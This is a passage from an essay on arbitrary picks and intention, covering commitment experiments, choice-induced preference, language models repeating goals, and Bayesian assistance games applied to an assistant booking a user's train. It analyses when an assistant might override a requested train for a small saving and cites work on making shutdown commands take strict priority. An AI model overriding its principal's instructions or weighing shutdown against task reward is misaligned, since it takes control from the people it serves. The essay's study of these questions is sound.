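The arranged drift produced the most striking difference, but the ties are a cleaner test. After the arranged drift, one restaurant is better by the player's own standard, so the choice is no longer a Buridan case. A player who still goes left has made a small mistake, which could have many causes, such as misjudging a distance. In a tie, neither route is a mistake, and a player who cared only about the number of steps would go each way about half the time, even if they counted carelessly. A consistent lean towards the first restaurant must therefore come from something else. The tie also matches the driver's situation at Page Mill Road.

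The 41 ties arose by chance, so at least nine of the 50 players contributed none. A second experiment created ties on purpose. Barriers kept the figure equally far from both restaurants for the first nine steps. When it then headed for one of them, a drift pushed it back to a square equally far from both. Of the 20 players, 19 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, compared with 11 of 20 model runs.

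Some of these results may only reflect players tapping quickly. After the arranged drift, two more presses of the left key make the left-hand restaurant the nearer one again, and one press is enough if the drift left the two restaurants equally near. A player who did this before noticing the drift would then be right to keep going left. Timing the key presses after the drift would show how much this matters.

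### Dots that appear later

Another game by Cheng and colleagues avoids this problem. Players move a figure around a grid, eating dots as fast as they can. There are always two dots on the screen, and when the player eats one, the other stays and a new one appears elsewhere. The new dot arrives before the player has moved towards the old one, so fast tapping can't favour the old dot.

When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, adults still went to the old one about 60% of the time, and they set off for it about 50 milliseconds sooner than for a new one. Cheng and colleagues think players had already decided to eat the old dot next while on their way to the previous one. This is plausible, but the old dot had also been on the screen longer, so players had more time to work out a route to it, whether or not they had decided to go there.

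Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave a shorter version of the game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. When the dots were equally far away, the six-year-olds chose the old dot 58.4% of the time, much like adults, but the five-year-olds chose it only 41.6% of the time. Across all distances, the figures were 56.6% and 44.2%. The children also took a test of attention in which they pressed one button if a cat appeared after a dog and another otherwise. Those who were better at keeping the first animal in mind tended to choose the old dot more often, with a correlation of 0.40, or 0.32 after adjusting for age.

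Zhai and colleagues suggest that new dots draw children's attention, and that sticking to a goal depends on resisting that distraction. A correlation among 49 children can't establish this, but if they are right, their explanation partly supports the later version of Sinhababu's theory, which gives attention a large role. A child might keep pursuing the old dot just because they keep attending to it, without also being in a separate state of having settled on it.

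### Paths that close off an option

Some of the restaurant maps included a crossroads where two equally short paths met. One path led to only one of the restaurants, while the other still allowed the player to reach either. The reward-maximizing model had no preference between the paths. People did, and it depended on how far they had already walked:

| Steps before the crossroads | How often people took the path to only one restaurant |
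|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures are too close to 50% to rule out chance, so Cheng and colleagues ran a further, preregistered experiment online. Players took the restricted path 64% of the time when the crossroads was four steps from the start. When the crossroads came immediately, they took it only 34% of the time, clearly below chance. For a separate group, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths left both options open. This group had neither preference, so the layout of the barriers had not caused them.

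The low figure at the start suggests that people avoided committing themselves when they had not had time to decide. The high figure after four steps is more surprising. Someone who has settled on the left-hand restaurant can get there just as quickly by the open path, so the intention to go there doesn't explain why they would take the restricted one. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, Bratman thought that people bind themselves in this way only in special cases.

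The restaurants were equally good throughout, yet players behaved one way when they had just started and the opposite way a few steps later. If their desires had merely been fluctuating around a tie, there would be no obvious reason for this reversal. A natural explanation is that they settled on a restaurant as they walked. But the experiment does not show whether being settled is a state of its own or, for example, a belief about where they will end up.

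### Playing alone and in company

People may stick to a pick because they want to look consistent. In a follow-up, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the restaurant game with the arranged drift in four settings, using 50 new players in each:

- Alone in a private room, 56% kept to their first restaurant.
- With an AI player on the same screen, which they believed was a person in another room, 88% did.
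- With a real person playing on the same screen, 92% did.
- With someone sitting behind them reading a book, 86% did.

The first figure is lower than the 70% in the original experiment, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size between two groups of 50. The increase when people were in company is much larger, and it made them play worse, since keeping to the first restaurant meant taking the longer route.

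The two settings with another player are harder to interpret because the restaurants may no longer have been tied. The researchers told everyone that it made no difference whether both players went to the same place. Even so, people ended up at a different restaurant from the AI player 70% of the time and from another human player 66% of the time. A player who had left one restaurant to the other player had a reason to stay away from it after the drift.

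The setting with the reader doesn't have this complication. The reader had no restaurant and was told not to watch, yet the share of players who kept to their pick was 30 percentage points higher than in the private room. A wish to look consistent would explain the increase. Bratman considered this ordinary desire as a way for past decisions to affect later action.

The 28 people who stuck to their first restaurant while alone are harder to explain. Careless play doesn't account for them, because when the drifts were random, players in the private room ended up at the farther restaurant only 1.8% of the time. Perhaps people care about being consistent in their own eyes, or act as though someone might be watching. A desire-belief theorist who offers either explanation needs evidence for it other than the persistence it is meant to explain.

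### What happens in the brain during a pick

Neuroscientists have studied the moment of picking more than what follows it. In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues had people press one of two buttons to select between two charities. In some rounds, the charity they selected could receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever button they pressed, so the press was arbitrary even if they liked one charity more.

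The researchers measured the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a voluntary movement. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet found that it began before people reported deciding to move, which many took as evidence against free will. Maoz and colleagues found it before the arbitrary presses, but it was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. In their model, random activity triggers an arbitrary press when it builds up past a threshold, while the values of the charities drive a deliberate one.

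In *Evidence of Change of Intention in Picking Situations* (2015), Furstenberg, Breska and colleagues asked people to press whichever of two buttons they liked, but first flashed an arrow too briefly for them to notice. Activity in the brain's motor areas shows which hand someone is preparing to move. When the arrow pointed to one side and people pressed the button on the other, this activity had first favoured the arrow's side and then switched. A pick can apparently begin with a bias the person is unaware of and change before they act.

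Both studies support the distinction between picking and choosing. They also make it plausible that small random events break ties, which partly supports the reply that fluctuations explain a pick. However, random activity in the preparation of a movement need not be a change in how much the person *wants* either option. The participants also acted on their picks immediately, so neither study can show what keeps a driver on a route for the rest of the day.

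### Does picking create a preference?

A desire-belief theorist could explain persistence more directly if people came to prefer whatever they had picked. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested a similar idea by asking people to rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate all the items again. People usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower.

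Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that ratings can move apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone rates two posters at 60 out of 100, but the ratings are imprecise and the person really values one at 62 and the other at 58. They will probably choose the first. If their next ratings are closer to the true values, a gap of four points appears, although choosing had no effect on what they liked. Chen and Risen tested this by asking some people for both sets of ratings before the choice. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the change.

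Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) avoided the problem in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* by making the choice blind. They told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see consciously, and asked them to choose one. In fact, the screen showed only meaningless symbols. The researchers then told people which destination they had supposedly chosen. People later rated that destination more highly than before, but not when a computer had made the choice for them. Since their existing tastes could not have guided the choice, Chen and Risen's explanation doesn't apply. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) reviewed studies designed to avoid the problem and also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

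There is good evidence that an arbitrary selection can create a preference, but it isn't clear that this happens in an ordinary Buridan case. People in the blind experiment could have reasoned that they must have seen the destination unconsciously and liked it, but a shopper holding one of two identical cans has no basis for thinking that. The new preference would also have to appear quickly and be fairly strong. In the restaurant game, it would have to be worth more than two steps to explain why someone walked eight steps when six would have been enough.

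### Could desires and beliefs produce the same results?

Cheng and colleagues rule out the view that people work out the best move afresh at every square and keep no record of where they were going. Desire-belief theorists don't have to hold that view, because people remember what they were doing, form beliefs about what they will do next and may dislike changing course. These theorists have at least three ways to explain the results.

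The simplest explanation is that many players never compared the restaurants again. Suppose a share *s* of players carry on without checking, while the rest take the shorter route, or pick a route at random if there is a tie. The share who keep to their first restaurant should then be *s* after the arranged drift and *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 in a tie. After the arranged drift, 70% kept to their first restaurant, so the model predicts 85% in ties. The actual figure for the two sets of ties combined was 49 out of 61, or 80%, which is close for such a simple model. Players would still have needed a lasting state, because the drift put them on a different square, and to carry on without comparing the restaurants they had to know which one they had been heading for. Bratman would call this state an intention, while a desire-belief theorist could call it a belief about where they were going.

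A second explanation is that players are reluctant to change plans. If a player would take up to *c* extra steps to avoid changing plans, they should keep to the longer route whenever *c* is more than 2, which would have to be true of most players in the original experiment. The dots game suggests a much weaker reluctance. In Cheng and colleagues' statistical model of that game, the log-odds of choosing the old dot are about 0.47 + 0.56*x*, where *x* is how many steps farther away the new dot is. The two choices are equally likely when *x* = −0.84, so the preference for the old dot is worth less than one step. Perhaps people become more reluctant once they have started moving, or perhaps fast tapping exaggerated the effect in the restaurant game.

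Cheng and colleagues doubt that saving mental effort fully explains the results, since replanning on an open grid is easy. In the earlier paper *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) add that if limited thinking time caused the preference for the restricted path, the preference should weaken as people had longer to think. Instead, it became stronger. This is a good objection to explaining the crossroads results by mental effort, but it is weaker against the same explanation of the drift results, because players had to respond to the drift immediately.

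The third explanation is a wish to be consistent or easy to understand, and the 2022 paper contains a model of it. The model works as follows:

1. The figure starts by moving in whatever way best serves both restaurants.
2. An imaginary observer estimates from the figure's moves which restaurant it is heading for.
3. Once the two estimates differ by more than 0.08, the model commits to one restaurant, with a higher chance of selecting the one the observer thinks more likely.
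4. From then on, only that restaurant counts as a reward, and the model gets an extra reward for moves that make its destination obvious.

Cheng and colleagues set the threshold and the size of the extra reward to fit people's choices at the crossroads. With the same settings, the model returned to its first restaurant in 90% of runs after a drift that left a tie, close to the 95% of people who did. The model does not predict that people will avoid the restricted path at the start, because it favors neither path before commitment.

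The researchers call this an intention model, but a desire-belief theorist could accept much of it. The simulated agent always maximizes reward. When it commits, it stops getting reward from one restaurant and starts getting reward from being understood, which amounts to a new preference and a new desire. Someone who thinks intention is a distinct state can reply that the model must still store *which* restaurant the agent has committed to, and that this record is the intention. Taken literally, the change in reward is also too extreme to describe people. If the chosen restaurant closed, the other would be worth nothing to the agent, while a hungry person would surely go there instead. A milder version, in which the chosen restaurant becomes only somewhat more attractive, would avoid this problem.

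Research on other kinds of goal gives some reason to doubt that version too. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, the psychologists Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that people persist with goals they have put nothing into, so reluctance to waste past effort can't be the full explanation. In one study they describe, by Chu and Schulz, adults and children chose between two goals and stuck to their choice when they later learned what it would require, even though they had not yet done any work towards it. In another, people already pursuing a goal responded more when it lost value than when an alternative gained the same amount.

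A fixed bonus on the chosen goal does not easily explain this asymmetry. Suppose two goals are each worth 10 and choosing one adds a bonus of 3. Taking 4 away from the chosen goal leaves it at 9 against 10, and adding 4 to the alternative leaves the chosen goal at 13 against 14. The person should be equally willing to switch in both cases. A fixed penalty for switching makes the same prediction. Holton and colleagues suggest instead that people monitor their current goal and filter out information about the others. The most persistent people in their study were also worse at reporting details about the alternatives. However, the goals in the study became more valuable or costly over time, so the results may not carry over to exact ties.

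The restaurant game could test the rival explanations more directly. After a drift that leaves a tie, the researchers could ask players to report both distances before moving again. This would make them compare the restaurants and interrupt any rapid tapping. If players then went each way equally often, they had probably been persisting because they hadn't reconsidered. If most still went to the first restaurant, a new preference or a cost of switching would be more likely, though they might also have an intention that survives comparing the options. The existing results are good evidence that people's picks have a lasting effect that guides their later moves. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that this effect must come from a state beyond desire and belief, which does not follow from the results.

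### Language models that repeat a goal

AI systems also return to goals they selected earlier. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player selected one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. People selected the same potion as in the previous round 54% of the time. The figure was 94% for Qwen3 32B, 93% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 35% for Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

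Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, so this was not a Buridan case. The high rates also had different causes. GPT-5 guessed correctly in 87% of rounds, mostly because it found one easy recipe and kept using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct in only 7% of rounds, so it wasn't repeating a success. In every run, it selected the first potion on the list most often.

Prompting models to reason step by step lowered the repetition rate to 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69% for Qwen3 32B, but GPT-5 still repeated itself 98% of the time. In a separate game about persisting with goals, Molinaro and colleagues found that most of the models again differed from people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had biases similar to people's. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

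A high rate of repetition is weak evidence that a model has settled on anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply have favoured the first potion on the list, like the navigation program that always returns the first of two equal routes. But the researchers included each model's earlier choices in its later prompts, so the models could also have been following that record. Changing the order of the potions partway through a run would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that followed its record would pick the same potion in its new position, while one that favoured the top of the list would switch to whichever potion was now first.

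## What an assistant can infer from a pick

Maya's assistant sees that she asked for the 9:40 but not why. She may prefer that train, or she may like both trains equally and have just picked one. Researchers usually treat this as an inference problem. The assistant starts with several hypotheses about what she values and uses her behaviour to judge which are more likely.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a standard version of the problem, the "assistance game". Each round has three steps:

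1. The person, who knows their own preference, acts.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and acts in response.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and on the person's preference.

Because the assistant and the person share a reward, the assistant does best by serving the person, but it has to find out what the person's goal is. The environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) allows for about 10⁴⁰⁰ different goals, but three hypotheses are enough for the example of Maya's trains.

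### From a choice to a preference

Let A be the 9:40 and B the 10:10. An option's utility is a number for how much Maya values it, and *d* is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Suppose the assistant thinks *d* is +1, 0 or −1, each with probability 1/3.

It also needs a rule connecting what she values to what she does. People sometimes select the option they like less, through carelessness for example, so the rule has to allow for mistakes. A common one is:

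probability of picking A = 1/(1 + exp(−2*d*))

Maya picks A 88% of the time if she prefers it, half the time if she has no preference, and 12% of the time if she prefers B. The number 2 sets how reliably she follows her preference, and a larger number would mean fewer mistakes. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a rule of this kind is the standard assumption when developers train AI systems on people's comparisons of two answers, and they usually fix the reliability at a single value.

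The assistant then updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of what Maya did under that hypothesis, and divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of picking A | Product | After one pick of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A (*d* = +1) | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
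| Tie (*d* = 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Prefers B (*d* = −1) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The assistant now leans towards A, with an expected advantage of 0.59 − 0.08 = 0.51. But its credence in a tie hasn't changed, because a pick of A had a 50% probability both under a tie and on average across the three hypotheses. This depends on the balanced starting point. If the assistant had begun with a probability of 1/2 for a preference for A and 1/4 for each of the other two hypotheses, a pick of A would have lowered its credence in a tie from 0.25 to 0.21.

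Suppose Maya makes the same trip a week later and picks B. The assistant's credence in a tie rises to 0.54, and the other two hypotheses get 0.23 each. This is because someone without a preference is more likely to produce a mixed record than someone who has one and makes a mistake.

People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way. *The Child as Econometrician* reports that a Bayesian model of how preferences relate to choices was consistent with children's judgments across a range of experiments. In simulations for *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), such estimates moved closer to a chooser's true preferences as observations increased.

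### When the same picks have another explanation

What an assistant can conclude from a mixed record depends heavily on the rule it uses for mistakes. If Maya is careless, and 0.5 replaces the 2 in the formula, one pick of each train raises the credence in a tie only from 0.33 to 0.35. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by estimating preferences and decision habits together. Different combinations of the two can explain the same choices, so an assistant that fixes one in advance may be too confident about the other.

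Maya might also have taken a different train the second time to find out what it was like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the usual rule describes a failure to get the best option, not learning or exploration. Her preferences may also have changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research suggesting that choosing changes preferences most often when they were already weak or uncertain. The example treats *d* as fixed, so it can't represent a preference that appears after the first pick.

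It also treats the two picks as independent. Suppose instead that when Maya has no preference, she repeats her last pick 80% of the time, about as often as players in the grid game kept to their first restaurant in a tie. If the other probabilities stay the same, a pick of A followed by B leaves the credence in a tie at 0.32, slightly lower than at the start, so a switch is good evidence of a tie only if people with no preference switch often.

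Habit can mislead the assistant in the other direction. If Maya has no preference but always names the earlier train, an assistant using the original rule will be 94% confident after five picks of A that she prefers A.

An assistant can make a different mistake when the options are incommensurable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who, like Omar, has no fixed way to weigh two values, and who may use one weight today and another tomorrow if an experimenter makes them choose. It proves that, under a simple model of how the weights vary, this person will look like someone with a single scale of value who makes random mistakes. An assistant that watched Omar favour the school on some days and the ship on others could therefore conclude that he values them about equally. It would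 then expect a small pay rise to settle his choice, but he would still be undecided.

Their solution is to learn two or more utilities for each option, and to let people answer that neither option is better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that multiple utilities are enough to identify incommensurable options. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are each better by some measure, but nobody finds that choice hard. Wang adds that two options can each be better in one respect even when a person values them equally. So the separate utilities don't show whether Omar is indifferent, is undecided or clearly prefers one option. The assistant would need to ask him, or see how he responds when one option improves a little.

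### Asking about the tie

The simplest way to find out about a tie is to let Maya report it, but many systems that learn from comparisons don't allow this. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Bradley-Terry, the usual model for comparing answers, doesn't allow for ties, and tests older extensions that do. In these extensions, a reported tie becomes more likely as the two options get closer in value.

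In one of these extensions, by Rao and Kupper, a single setting controls how readily people report ties. Suppose we set it so that, when *d* = 0, Maya is equally likely to name train A, name train B or say "either". One answer of "either" then raises the credence in a tie from 0.33 to 0.53, nearly as much as a pick of each train did. If she names A when she could have said "either", the credence falls to 0.28. A pick is therefore better evidence of a preference when the person could easily have said they had none.

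*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that people comparing chatbots often declare a tie, and that earlier work had counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. That may be good enough for ranking chatbots, but it doesn't distinguish one person who finds two chatbots equal from two people with opposite preferences.

### An assistant that knows about the tie

Suppose Maya has convinced the assistant that she values the two trains exactly equally. It gives *d* = 0 a probability of 1, and no pick can change that, so it learns nothing about value from her request for the 9:40. If the 10:10 then becomes cheaper by an amount worth 0.1 on the same scale, the 10:10 is worth 0.1 more than the 9:40 and the assistant books it.

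An assistant that is still unsure behaves differently. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that when each decision is independent of the next, a robot does best by taking the action with the highest expected value, given what the person's orders have revealed about their preferences. The table shows what happens if an assistant follows this rule and Maya asks for A after picking each train equally often.

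| Earlier picks | Credence in a tie after the new request | Expected advantage of A | Train booked if B saves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.51 | A |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.35 | A |
| Two of each | 0.74 | 0.20 | A |
| Three of each | 0.87 | 0.098 | B |
| Certain of a tie | 1 | 0 | B |

At first the assistant books the train Maya asked for because she might prefer it. As it becomes more certain that she has no preference, it will book the other train for a smaller and smaller saving. It complied because it was uncertain about her preferences, so learning more about them removes its reason to comply.

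If the prices are the same, expected value allows either train. One of Milli and colleagues' theorems assumes that when several actions are equally good and the person has ordered one of them, the robot carries out that order. This is a sensible rule for breaking ties, but it doesn't follow from the person's preferences.

### A value for honouring the pick

One repair is to suppose that Maya values having her picks honoured, and that this is worth 0.2 to her. Her request for the 9:40 then makes A worth 0.2, while B is worth 0.1 because of its saving, so the assistant books A. This change fits easily into an assistance game, because the reward there can depend on both the person's action and the assistant's, and the extra 0.2 is a reward for the two matching.

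This differs from supposing that picking the 9:40 made her prefer it. If she asks for the 10:10 instead before the assistant has booked anything, the 0.2 moves to B, whereas a new preference for the 9:40 would remain.

The repair assumes that Maya cares whether the assistant follows her request, even when the alternative is just as good for her, and that the designer knows how much she cares. Her requests reveal little about how much, because an obedient assistant gives her the 0.2 whichever train she names. Asking whether she would like to switch to save money doesn't measure it either, because if she says yes, the 10:10 is her new pick and she gets both the saving and the 0.2. The best evidence would be her reaction when an assistant substitutes a train without asking, but overriding her request is an undesirable way to collect data.

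In Milli and colleagues' analysis, a robot whose model omits some of what matters to the person is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors is more obedient. If designers are unsure whether people mind an assistant overriding their picks, the more cautious choice is to include a term for that in the assistant's model.

A saving of 0.3 would outweigh a bonus of 0.2 and make the assistant book B. Benavoli and colleagues find the same limit with a more serious instruction, the command to shut down. They show that a fixed bonus for obeying secures compliance only if it is larger than any difference the task itself could make, and that the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. They propose giving the command strict priority, so that the system considers other merits only when choosing between equally obedient options. This makes sense for an emergency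 stop, but applied to Maya's pick, it would make the assistant pay for the 9:40 even if the 10:10 became free.

### The pick as a goal

The other repair is for the assistant to infer what Maya is trying to do, as well as how much she values each train. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes the general method, Bayesian inverse planning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the goals that would make those actions likely. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies it to a robot and a person on a building task. For each structure the person might have in mind, a language model generates plausible actions. The system compares these with what the person did and uses the resulting probabilities to plan the robot's moves and talk to the person.

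Maya's goal could be to take the 9:40, the 10:10, or either. Suppose each goal has a probability of 1/3, someone set on one train names it 98% of the time and the other train 2% of the time, and someone who would take either names each half the time. After Maya requests the 9:40, the probabilities are 0.65, 0.01 and 0.33. The probability of "either" hasn't changed, just as the probability of a tie didn't, so changing the hypotheses from values to goals makes no difference by itself.

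It makes a difference once Maya can leave the question open. If people who would take either train say so 80% of the time and name each train only 10% of the time, the probabilities after she requests the 9:40 become 0.89, 0.02 and 0.09. The assistant can conclude that the 9:40 is probably her goal even if it is certain that she values the trains equally, because she can have the 9:40 as a goal without preferring it.

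Booking the 9:40 now gives her a 0.98 probability of achieving her goal, compared with 0.11 for the 10:10. If achieving the goal is worth 1, the difference of 0.87 outweighs a saving of 0.1.

This repair needs three assumptions:

- Maya's goal can be more specific than her preferences.
- She will still have the goal when the assistant acts.
- Achieving it counts in favour of an action, by an amount the designer has to supply.

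The assistant's choice also depends on which goals the designer lists. If the only goal listed were "visit her sister on Saturday", both trains would achieve it and the assistant would book the cheaper one.

The repair does not require Bratman's view of intention. *For a science of layered mechanisms* describes intentions as goals that have passed several stages of evaluation and now drive action or are ready to, and it rejects the idea that they are a separate basic kind of state. A desire-belief theorist could also say that the assistant is estimating which train Maya believes she will take. Goal inference may therefore work well without showing which account of intention is right.

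### Predicting what someone will do and helping them do it

A prediction about what someone will do is useful to anyone, whatever they want for that person. Suppose the assistant learns that Maya usually oversleeps on Saturdays and predicts that she will miss the 9:40 train. This gives it a reason to set another alarm, but no reason to help her oversleep. If it instead correctly predicts that she will catch the train, a burglar could use that prediction to work out when her flat will be empty.

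Some technical definitions of intention are purely predictive. *Intentional policy graphs* explains the behaviour of artificial agents by estimating how likely an agent is to fulfil each of its desires. It assesses each desire separately and attributes an intention when the probability reaches a "commitment threshold". Suppose a driver has not yet picked a road and is 50% likely to take each. With a threshold of 0.4, the driver intends to take both roads, and with a threshold of 0.6, neither. After the driver picks 101, the probability of taking it should rise, and the method would attribute only that intention. This is useful for forecasting, but the probability doesn't measure whether the driver has settled on a road.

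*No Intentions in the Brain* argues that when people talk about intentions they are partly expressing commitments, and that they attribute intentions to evaluate and regulate conduct as well as to predict it. On this view, when Maya tells the assistant that she is taking the 9:40, she is expressing a commitment as well as giving a forecast. If she then absent-mindedly boards the 10:10, she has made a mistake by her own standards as well as doing something improbable.

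A prediction gives the assistant a reason to help only when combined with a premise about what is worth bringing about. In the two repairs, that premise is a value of 0.2 for honouring her pick or 1 for achieving her goal. Neither number can be derived from Bayes' theorem, and whether an assistant ought to comply with an arbitrary pick at all is a separate question.

### Do current systems record commitment?

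AI researchers once gave intention a larger role. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) describes how Bratman's work led to systems with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Even before deep learning became dominant, researchers had largely replaced these states with probabilities, learned policies and measures of optimality. An assistant built the newer way can calculate which train is best, but that calculation doesn't naturally account for Maya having already decided which one to take.

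In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on recent interactive systems from eleven human-computer interaction research venues, and classified each system by six features of the user intent it acts on. One feature, which they take from Bratman, is commitment: whether the system treats a request as a desire, which it may weigh against other things or set aside, or as an intention, which it should carry out. Almost none of the systems made this distinction. They acted on whatever the user communicated. Ram and colleagues found so little to classify that they described what the two categories would mean instead of listing how systems handle them.

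The review covers tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so it doesn't show how booking assistants behave. It also classifies systems by how papers describe them. Even without a separate record of how committed the user is, a chatbot might well respond differently to "I'm leaning towards the 9:40" and "book the 9:40", but that would depend on how it interprets the words each time.

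Systems do more to handle details that a user has left open. Suppose Maya asks for "a train on Saturday morning". Ram and colleagues distinguish three situations, which need different responses:

- She would accept any reasonable train, so the assistant can select one and let her change it.
- She has the 9:40 in mind but hasn't said so, so the assistant should check its guess with her.
- She hasn't decided but isn't indifferent, so it could show her some options and let her work out what she wants.

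Her request resembles a Buridan case only in the first situation. In the third, she might pick the first train on the assistant's list just to finish the task. Ram and colleagues note that when a system offers the options, a different set would have produced a different intent, so a user's pick may reflect the options listed more than the user's own preferences.

The review also classifies systems by how long they keep a user's intent. Some use it for only one turn, and in others it loses influence as newer material accumulates. Maya's pick on Monday has to last until the assistant buys the ticket. If the assistant has lost it by then and compares the trains again, it is like the navigation program that recalculates its route at every junction.

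Ram and colleagues suggest that future systems should estimate the user's commitment to an option separately from their confidence about what the user means. An assistant could be almost certain that Maya is talking about the 9:40 while she is only considering it. It might then show her the booking without paying for it, and buy the ticket once she has settled. This would suit Buridan cases, but they have not tested it. An assistant would also still need a way to tell a firm pick from a tentative one, such as asking.

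Another line of research tries to avoid inferring preferences. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that protects people's ability to achieve whatever goals they have. Such a robot might ask for confirmation in case the person has made a mistake, but it would eventually obey, since otherwise a person who did want what they commanded couldn't achieve it. It would also commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what the robot will do.

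*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an example in which a robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press button 1 or button 2. The buttons have no meaning at first, so the person has no reason to prefer either one. The robot can commit to doing A for button 1 and B for button 2, or the other way round. Either commitment lets the person choose the task, and the robot doesn't need to know why they want it. If Maya controlled the choice between the 9:40 and the 10:10 in this way, her pick would determine the train even if she had no preference. But the robot faces a Buridan case first, because the two commitments are equally good and it can make only one.

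## Whether a principal's arbitrary pick binds an assistant

A passenger gets into a taxi and says, "Take 101, please." Route 280 would be just as good, and they both know it. Most people would think the driver should now take 101, even though it is no better than 280 and the passenger doesn't prefer it. Maya's assistant is in the same position when she asks for the 9:40. It can't work out what to do by estimating what she values, because it may already know that she values the two trains equally.

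### Two things an order can do

An order gives a *content-independent* reason to comply if that reason doesn't depend on the merits of the action ordered. If the passenger had said "280", the driver would have had the same reason to take 280. Noam Gur credits the idea to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and adds that Joseph Raz adopted it. In his 1982 essay on commands, translated into Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997), Hart criticises Jeremy Bentham's attempt to explain law through notions such as command and habits of obedience. A habit of obeying doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to obey, so training an assistant to comply with requests leaves open whether it has a reason to.

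Flanigan (2019), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, explains content-independence by asking what makes something a reason. Flanigan argues that we have moral reasons to obey the law because it is the law. Similarly, the driver's reason is content-independent if it exists because the passenger asked for 101, whatever 101 is like. This is easier to see with a pick than with most orders, since in a tie the road's merits can't make the difference.

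Raz thought that orders also give *exclusionary* reasons, which Areias (2022) defines in *Getting Exclusionary Reasons Right* as second-order reasons to refrain from acting for some other reasons. Suppose the driver finds 280 slightly prettier. If the order were just one more consideration in favour of 101, very good scenery could outweigh it. But if the order gives an exclusionary reason, the driver should leave the scenery out of the decision, however good it is. On Raz's view, as Moreso (2024) describes it in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, a legal norm gives people a "protected" reason, meaning a first-order reason to do what the norm requires together with an exclusionary reason not to act on the reasons against doing it.

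Raz considered exclusionary reasons common in ordinary life, not just in law, as Heuer (2023) notes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* traces Raz's use of the idea in law, authority and promising over 50 years.

When two roads are exactly tied, any reason to take 101, however weak, is enough to settle the choice, and an exclusionary reason has no further effect. The two kinds of reason lead to different choices only when something favours the other road, so cases that test a pick's authority have to include small advantages for the option the principal did not pick.

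### Where the authority could come from

Suppose Maya picked the 9:40 on Monday. At least four things could give her assistant a reason to book it:

- *Her instruction*: she told the assistant to book that train.
- *Her intention*: she has settled on that train, whether or not she has told anyone.
- *Her preference for being obeyed*: she likes the assistant to honour her picks.
- *Her reliance*: she has arranged other things on the assumption that she will be on that train.

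One explanation of an instruction's authority starts from what people can demand of each other. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* agrees with Raz that authoritative directives give exclusionary reasons, but argues that they do so because genuine authority entails accountability for compliance. On this view, Maya's request matters because she is entitled to make it and can hold the assistant (or the company behind it) to account if it books something else. A stranger who told the assistant to book the 10:10 would not have that standing.

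A principal's intention could give her assistant a reason even if, as the bootstrapping objection holds, people can't create reasons for themselves just by deciding to do something. Suppose a man is packing a bag for a friend in hospital, and he can tell from her half-filled suitcase that she had settled on her grey coat rather than her equally warm blue one. She could change her mind for no reason, but it would be a little presumptuous of him to change it for her by packing the blue one. This can't be true of every intention, since a poisoner's decision gives an accomplice no reason to buy arsenic. It is more plausible for decisions that are the person's own business.

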